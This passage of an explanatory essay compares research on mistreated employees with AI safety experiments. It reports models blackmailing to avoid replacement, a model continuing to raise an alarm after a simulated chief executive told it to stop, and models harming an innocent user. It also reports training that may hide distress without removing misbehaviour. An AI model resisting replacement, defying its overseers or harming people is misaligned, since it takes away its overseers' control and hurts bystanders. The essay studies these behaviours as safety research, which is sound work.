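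A conflict of goals explains the blackmail test results better than mistreatment does. According to The Jerusalem Post, misconduct in Anthropic's 2025 tests was most likely when a model faced replacement or when its assigned goals conflicted. Human employees can usually complain or resign, but the researchers warned that they had deliberately limited the models to a choice between failure and harm (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

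A model can also defy its employer for reasons unrelated to how it is treated. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a test in which Claude reported that a new model seemed to have failed a safety test. A simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive told Claude to stop, but it kept raising the alarm.

Jhaveri and colleagues doubt that goals are the whole explanation. In Anthropic's steering experiment, strengthening desperation raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, although the model's goal and the facts of the case stayed the same. More than one explanation can also apply at once. A model might cheat because its task is impossible, and cheat more readily because the situation resembles stories about desperate people.

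Researchers could separate several of these explanations with one experiment. A manager would tell a model that it will be replaced, either politely or with insults. The model would then have a chance to do harm, which would prevent the replacement in some trials but not in others. If only a conflict of goals matters, the model should do harm when that would keep it in service, however polite the manager is. If the model is enacting an aggrieved worker, insults should also lead it to do harm that doesn't prevent the replacement.

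### Comparing predictions from the research on people

The research on people suggests several predictions about how mistreated models would behave. The table compares these predictions with the available results. "Untested" means no experiment described here measured the relevant harmful behavior.

| Finding about people | AI result | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair pay matters most when treatment is also poor | Untested | Hall and colleagues varied pay and tone but measured attitudes |
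| A good explanation reduces harm | Untested | Some models resumed cooperation after an apology with compensation |
| Support protects against a bad supervisor | Weakly matched | Protective coworkers reduced harm by 5.8 points in Workerville |
| Support protects against an older grievance | Contradicted | Kind colleagues increased harm by 14.5 points among agents with hostile memories |
| Anger spreads to innocent targets | Untested | Models harmed a blameless user after researchers strengthened "pain" |
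| Individuals differ in how they react | Matched between models | Some models ended abusive conversations often, others never |

Worthless credits are a poor test of unfair pay. An agent on a long task might care more about computing time, or at least need it to finish. A manager could assign two agents the same work, arbitrarily give one of them half as much computing time, and tell it so either politely or rudely. If sabotage were much more common when an agent got both less time and rude treatment than when it got only one of them, the result would resemble the one at the manufacturing plant.

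Kutasov and colleagues found that models learn to behave better from reasons than from examples alone. Reasons in training change how a model acts in general, whereas the company president who explained the pay cut changed how workers saw something that had already happened to them. The finding therefore doesn't show that an explanation like the president's would reduce harm by a model.

The results on support are weak evidence either way, because the support and the hostile memories in Workerville were both mixed with advice about taking risks.

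Models differ widely, but not quite in the way people do. Agreeable people react less strongly to unfair treatment, and something similar happened with two versions of Gemma, one trained to have a joyful character and the other trained on documents that presented failure in a better light. Seven rejections raised misbehavior by 15.5 percentage points in the original model. The effect was 12.5 points smaller in the joyful version and 18.7 points smaller in the other. Both differences came from deliberate training, whereas an agreeable employee is usually agreeable before being hired.

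### Developers can train the response

Employers can choose whom to hire and teach staff to stay polite, but they can't give a resentful employee a different temperament. Developers can come closer to doing this with a model. Jhaveri and colleagues cite research in which a small amount of extra training removed Gemma's frustration after rejection.

How well such training works depends on what it teaches. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down a chance to do harm, in scenarios much like the tests. The average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included more ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced it to about 1%. Nobody tempted or threatened the AI in those conversations, so the model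 applied to its own conduct what it had learned from advising people.

Good results on a test can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on similar scenarios, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved much more often than later models with broader training. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

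Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, are more optimistic. They had AI agents devise training against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not optimized for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These problems already have good public tests that developers can use as targets, but no comparable test covers, for example, an agent that works for weeks under an insulting manager.

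Training that made two versions of Gemma less sensitive to rejection also made them worse at correcting mistakes. The joyful version caught about 25% of planted errors, compared with 41% for the original. A worker who never gets frustrated may likewise fail to notice that a method isn't working.

Developers can train a model to reply calmly to abuse, so a calm reply is weak evidence about how else the abuse has affected the model. Jhaveri and colleagues warn that training may suppress signs of distress without removing the tendency to misbehave. Employees also hide their anger, but their employers can't directly alter their brains to make them do so.

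### Copies of one model may respond alike

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup* (2026) points out that developers can pause or restart an artificial mind, or run copies of it in parallel. If a company replaces 1,000 clerks with 1,000 copies of one model, all the copies will have the same temperament.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of clerks will destroy records if a manager humiliates them. If managers humiliate 1,000 clerks, the company can be fairly sure that about 10 will destroy records. Now suppose the company uses 1,000 copies of one model instead, and there is a 1% chance that the model has this disposition. If managers treat every copy the same way, the expected number of cases is still 10, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. A company can plan for about 10 cases more easily than for a small chance of losing all its records at once.

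Copies of a model will not behave identically, because each has a different conversation and models choose their words partly at random. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, ended half of its abusive conversations and stayed in the other half. But copies share the same set of probabilities, so a change in conditions can shift all of them in the same direction. If a software update makes every manager's message sound like a rejection, every copy may start to cut corners at the same time. A repair also reaches every copy, whereas an employer cannot improve the judgment of 1,000 clerks overnight.

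Copies of an AI agent can diverge if they keep separate memories. One with a year of notes from a hostile department might respond differently from one with notes from a friendly department. Sharing notes would keep the copies more alike, but it could also spread one agent's grievance to the others, much as indignant friends can persuade a dismissed worker that the dismissal was discriminatory.

### The cases for and against the analogy

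Jhaveri and colleagues argue that the analogy should be taken seriously. They define functional welfare as a set of welfare-like behaviors that vary with a model's sense of how well it is doing. In people, frustration is useful because it signals that an approach isn't working. A model on a long task also has to decide whether to persist, try something else or give up, and it learned about such decisions from people who were rarely calm when making them. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore expect these states to become more consistent as models work for longer and acquire more stable characters. They recommend testing models after a run of failures as well as at the start of a conversation.

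The Center for AI Safety says that learning to avoid aggravating AI systems is increasingly vital. It also argues that confining a capable AI will make it obey under pressure without real concern for people. The second claim comes from an ethical theory, and the preference scores do not test it.

Williams argues against this view. The experiments identify internal states that vary in strength and arise without prompting, but preferences, judgments and beliefs about a character's feelings would also fit that description. Unpleasant feelings normally push people to end or avoid whatever causes them, and researchers have barely tested whether the patterns in models have this effect. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, strengthening the pattern for either happiness or sadness made blackmail less common, which is hard to explain if harm simply increases with bad feeling.

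Xiao and colleagues think that measures of AI welfare are meaningless because developers shape both the model and the signs that supposedly reveal its condition. A developer who rewards cheerful answers will get a cheerful model and a good welfare score. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that a functional state only needs to predict behavior, including behavior that wasn't used to define it.

Their results only partly pass that test. Internal signs of frustration predicted when Gemma would break rules, but its chances to break them came in the same kind of conversation as the rejections. When Gemma had to correct arithmetic errors instead, it did no worse after being rejected.
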